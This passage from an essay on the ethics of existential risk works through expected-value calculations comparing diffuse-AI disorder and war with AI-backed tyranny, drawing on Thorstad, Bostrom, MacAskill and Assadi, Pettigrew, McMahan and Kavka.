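Suppose a policy removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk. It raises the chance of surviving the century by *fk*, and people who survive it can expect 1 / *k* centuries, counting this one. The gain is therefore

*fk* × 1 / *k* = *f* centuries.

Even removing all of this century's risk would be worth only one century, whatever the initial risk. A higher *k* means greater danger now, but it also means that people saved now will probably die out sooner.

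This changes how heavily the deaths in a war weigh against the future. With ten billion people alive, a century contains a trillion years of human life. If a war killed five billion people who would each have lived another 40 years, it would destroy 200 billion years of life. That is 5% of the expected future if the risk is 20% per century, but only 0.02% if the risk is 0.1%. So people who expect constant danger should give the immediate deaths more weight, even if they value future people equally.

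The result changes if humanity is in a time of perils that will end. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one, humanity can expect 800 more centuries, and removing this century's risk would add another 200. Thorstad thinks the evidence for such a drop in risk is weak. In a diffuse AI world, the drop would require defences or agreements that kept many armed actors safe for thousands of years. A monopoly might lower the risk sooner, but it could also make a tyranny last longer.

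*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) applies the same point to a well-known biosecurity estimate. One version put the cost of a large programme at $18 to $50 for each future year of life saved. It assumed that people saved from engineered germs would face no other danger for a million years. When Thorstad included a total existential risk of 20% per century, the cost rose to between $7,100 and $20,000.

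### One calculation for disorder

A simple calculation brings the main uncertainties about disorder together. Let *e* be the chance that a catastrophe causes extinction, *r* the chance that survivors recover, *x* the risk of an existential catastrophe on the second run through the time of perils, and *c* the chance that people correct course. Each of the last three assumes that the earlier steps went well. The chance that disorder ends well is then

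(1 − *e*) × *r* × (1 − *x*) × *c*.

The hopeful and gloomy inputs below are illustrative. The evidence on death tolls, rebuilding and second attempts is too weak to rule out either set, and nobody has measured *c*. The chance that disorder ends well is about 45% with the hopeful inputs (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.83 × 0.6) and about 7% with the gloomy ones (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3).

| Input | Hopeful | Gloomy | Hopeful case with only this input made gloomy | Gloomy case with only this input made hopeful |
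|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction (*e*) | 5% | 30% | 33% | Just under 10% |
| Recovery (*r*) | 95% | 70% | 33% | Just under 10% |
| Catastrophe on the second run (*x*) | 17% | 50% | 27% | 12% |
| Course correction (*c*) | 60% | 30% | 22% | 15% |

If people under an AI-backed tyranny have a 10% chance of escaping it and then doing well, disorder is much better than tyranny with the hopeful inputs and slightly worse with the gloomy ones. If the chance were 1%, disorder would be better in both cases, and if it were 50%, tyranny would be better in both.

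With these inputs, the result depends most on course correction. Halving *c* halves the result, and moving any other input between its hopeful and gloomy values has a smaller effect. Disorder is better than tyranny when *c* is above about 13% if the other inputs are hopeful, or above 41% if they are gloomy. This makes a firm answer hard to reach, because the evidence about later values and institutions is weaker than the evidence about harvests or fallout.

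The inputs also affect one another, since survivors who learned to inspect each other's data centres would probably have a lower *x* and a higher *c*. The formula allows only one setback, so it is too optimistic if civilization is likely to collapse repeatedly.

None of these percentages includes the deaths, which belong beside them.

| Path | Chance that it ends well | Deaths along the way |
|---|---|---|
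| Disorder, hopeful inputs | 45% | Possibly billions, and everyone in 5% of cases |
| Disorder, gloomy inputs | 7% | Possibly billions, and everyone in 30% of cases |
| Tyranny | 10% | Perhaps few at first, though past totalitarian regimes killed millions |

Subtracting the deaths from the value of the future gives a result that depends almost entirely on how large that future is. Bostrom has estimated that the Earth could support at least 10 million billion more lives. Five billion deaths would be one two-millionth of that number, too small to change any of the percentages. Thorstad objects that humanity is very unlikely to survive the billion years it would take to live all those lives. Even if existential risk fell to 1.6 in a million per century, the chance of lasting that long would be about one in ten million. On a person-affecting view, the deaths would outweigh nearly everything else.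 Keeping the deaths separate makes the choice easier to see. Anyone who prefers disorder on the hopeful inputs is accepting possibly billions of deaths for a 35-percentage-point higher chance of a good long-term outcome.

### When futures are neither good nor worthless

The calculation treats every future as either a success or a failure. Bostrom has suggested a rule of thumb consistent with this, "Maxipok", under which people acting for the good of everyone should maximize the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi argued against the rule in a January 2026 essay for Forethought. They think it works only if nearly all likely futures are either extremely good or close to worthless.

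Futures might divide this sharply if every surviving society eventually discovered the best way to live and adopted it. MacAskill and Assadi reply that a dictator could learn what was right and not care, or could avoid hearing the arguments. The same division might occur if there were a low limit on how good any future could be, so that most surviving societies came close to it. But bad futures would still differ in how bad they were, because a world of suffering can always be larger. Futures might also divide sharply if the best use of resources were thousands of times better than any other. Even then, groups with different values could share the resources, so that some were put to the best use and many to mediocre ones.

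To illustrate the problem with Maxipok, MacAskill and Assadi imagine a world government that would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to zero, but would also be more authoritarian and less diverse, permanently lowering the value of civilization by 5%. If a future without the government is worth 100 when humanity survives, then refusing the government is worth 99 on average and accepting it is worth 95. Under Maxipok, accepting the government is the better choice, even though the government does more harm than good. It would be worth accepting only if the risk it removed was above 5%.

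Counting some futures as partly good also changes the comparison between disorder and tyranny. Suppose a good future is worth 100, a recovered society that never corrects course is worth 40, and extinction, permanent collapse and a failed second run are worth 0. Disorder is then worth about 57 with the hopeful inputs and 14 with the gloomy ones. The value of tyranny, with the same 10% chance of escape, depends on what life is like for those who never escape.

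| Value of a tyranny that nobody escapes | Average value of the tyranny path | Better than disorder? |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | −35 | No |
| 0 | 10 | No |
| 30 | 37 | Only with the gloomy inputs |
| 60 | 64 | Yes |

If every failure counts as zero, tyranny is slightly better than disorder with the pessimistic inputs. It loses that advantage if a society that recovers without reforming is worth 40 and a tyranny that never ends is still worth zero. But a fairly comfortable tyranny, worth 60, is better than disorder even with the optimistic inputs.

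A cautious person may rank the paths differently while agreeing with all of these values. Many people would take 30 units of something good for certain over an even chance of 100 or nothing, although the gamble averages 50. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, considers decision rules that reflect caution by giving extra weight to the worst possible results. In Pettigrew's model, the worst result is a billion years in which most people suffer constantly, perhaps as slaves of a small ruling group. A sufficiently cautious rule can then favour bringing extinction forward, because extinction removes the chance of that future. Pettigrew doesn't endorse this conclusion and notes that many readers will take it as a reason to reject one of the assumptions. In the choice between disorder and tyranny, such a rule would favour disorder if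 tyranny meant misery, but much less clearly if tyranny meant comfort without power.

### If most disorder is limited war

Most wars end well short of collapse. After a limited war, people don't have to avoid extinction or rebuild industry, so *e* and *r* drop out of the calculation. They still have to get through the time of perils and correct course. The chance of a good outcome is 50% with the optimistic values of *x* and *c*, and 15% with the pessimistic ones.

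Suppose 95% of major conflicts stay limited and the other 5% cause a collapse. With the gloomy inputs, the chance that disorder ends well rises from about 7% to nearly 15%, so disorder becomes better than a tyranny with a 10% chance of escape. Expected deaths also fall, to about 251 million per conflict if a limited war kills a million people and a collapse kills five billion. Almost all of those expected deaths come from the rare collapses, so judging by a typical war would understate the danger.

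If the outcomes of 20 such conflicts were independent, the chance of at least one collapse would be 64%. The case for tolerating disorder is therefore much stronger if limited wars are both mild and infrequent.

### Choosing a policy instead of an outcome

Governments choose policies that make war or tyranny more or less likely, rather than choosing directly between the two. So someone who thinks tyranny is the worse outcome can still support more concentrated control of AI if they think it would prevent enough wars.

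McMahan's essay is a close precedent. He argued that nuclear war would be worse than Soviet domination. To conclude that the United States should give up its nuclear weapons, he also had to argue that disarmament would not raise the chance of domination significantly more than it lowered the chance of war.

Made-up numbers show how the same reasoning applies to AI. Suppose a future with neither disaster is worth 100 points, disorder 45 and tyranny 10, as in the hopeful case. Suppose also that diffuse AI carries a 20% chance of disorder and a 1% chance of tyranny, while a particular plan to concentrate it carries chances of 3% and 5%. The average loss is 11.9 points under diffuse AI (0.20 × 55 + 0.01 × 90) and about 6.2 points under the plan (0.03 × 55 + 0.05 × 90). Concentration is better here even though tyranny is the worse outcome. If disorder kills five billion people, the plan also cuts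 expected deaths from 1 billion to 150 million.

If the plan instead carries a 15% chance of tyranny, its average loss rises to about 15.2 points. Diffuse AI is then better for the long-term future but still leads to 850 million more expected deaths than the plan. Calculating long-term value cannot show whether that exchange is acceptable.

The philosopher Gregory Kavka, whom McMahan discusses, proposed a rule for people who can rank disasters but have no reliable figures for their probability or badness. They should choose whichever policy makes it least likely that any disaster will happen. In the last example, this favours concentration, where the total chance of disaster is 18%, compared with 21% under diffuse AI. People can apply the rule without saying how much worse tyranny is than war, but because the rule ignores that difference, it can favour a policy that makes the worse disaster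 far more likely.

McMahan also assumed that Soviet domination would not last forever. That assumption would fail if AI made a tyranny permanent, so his ranking of the two outcomes does not automatically apply to AI. He acknowledged that a third policy, such as keeping only enough nuclear weapons to deter a nuclear attack, might be better than either of the two he compared. For AI, a third policy might be mutual inspection of data centres, or joint controls that expire unless countries renew them. Either could lower the chance of war without giving one government lasting control of everyone else.
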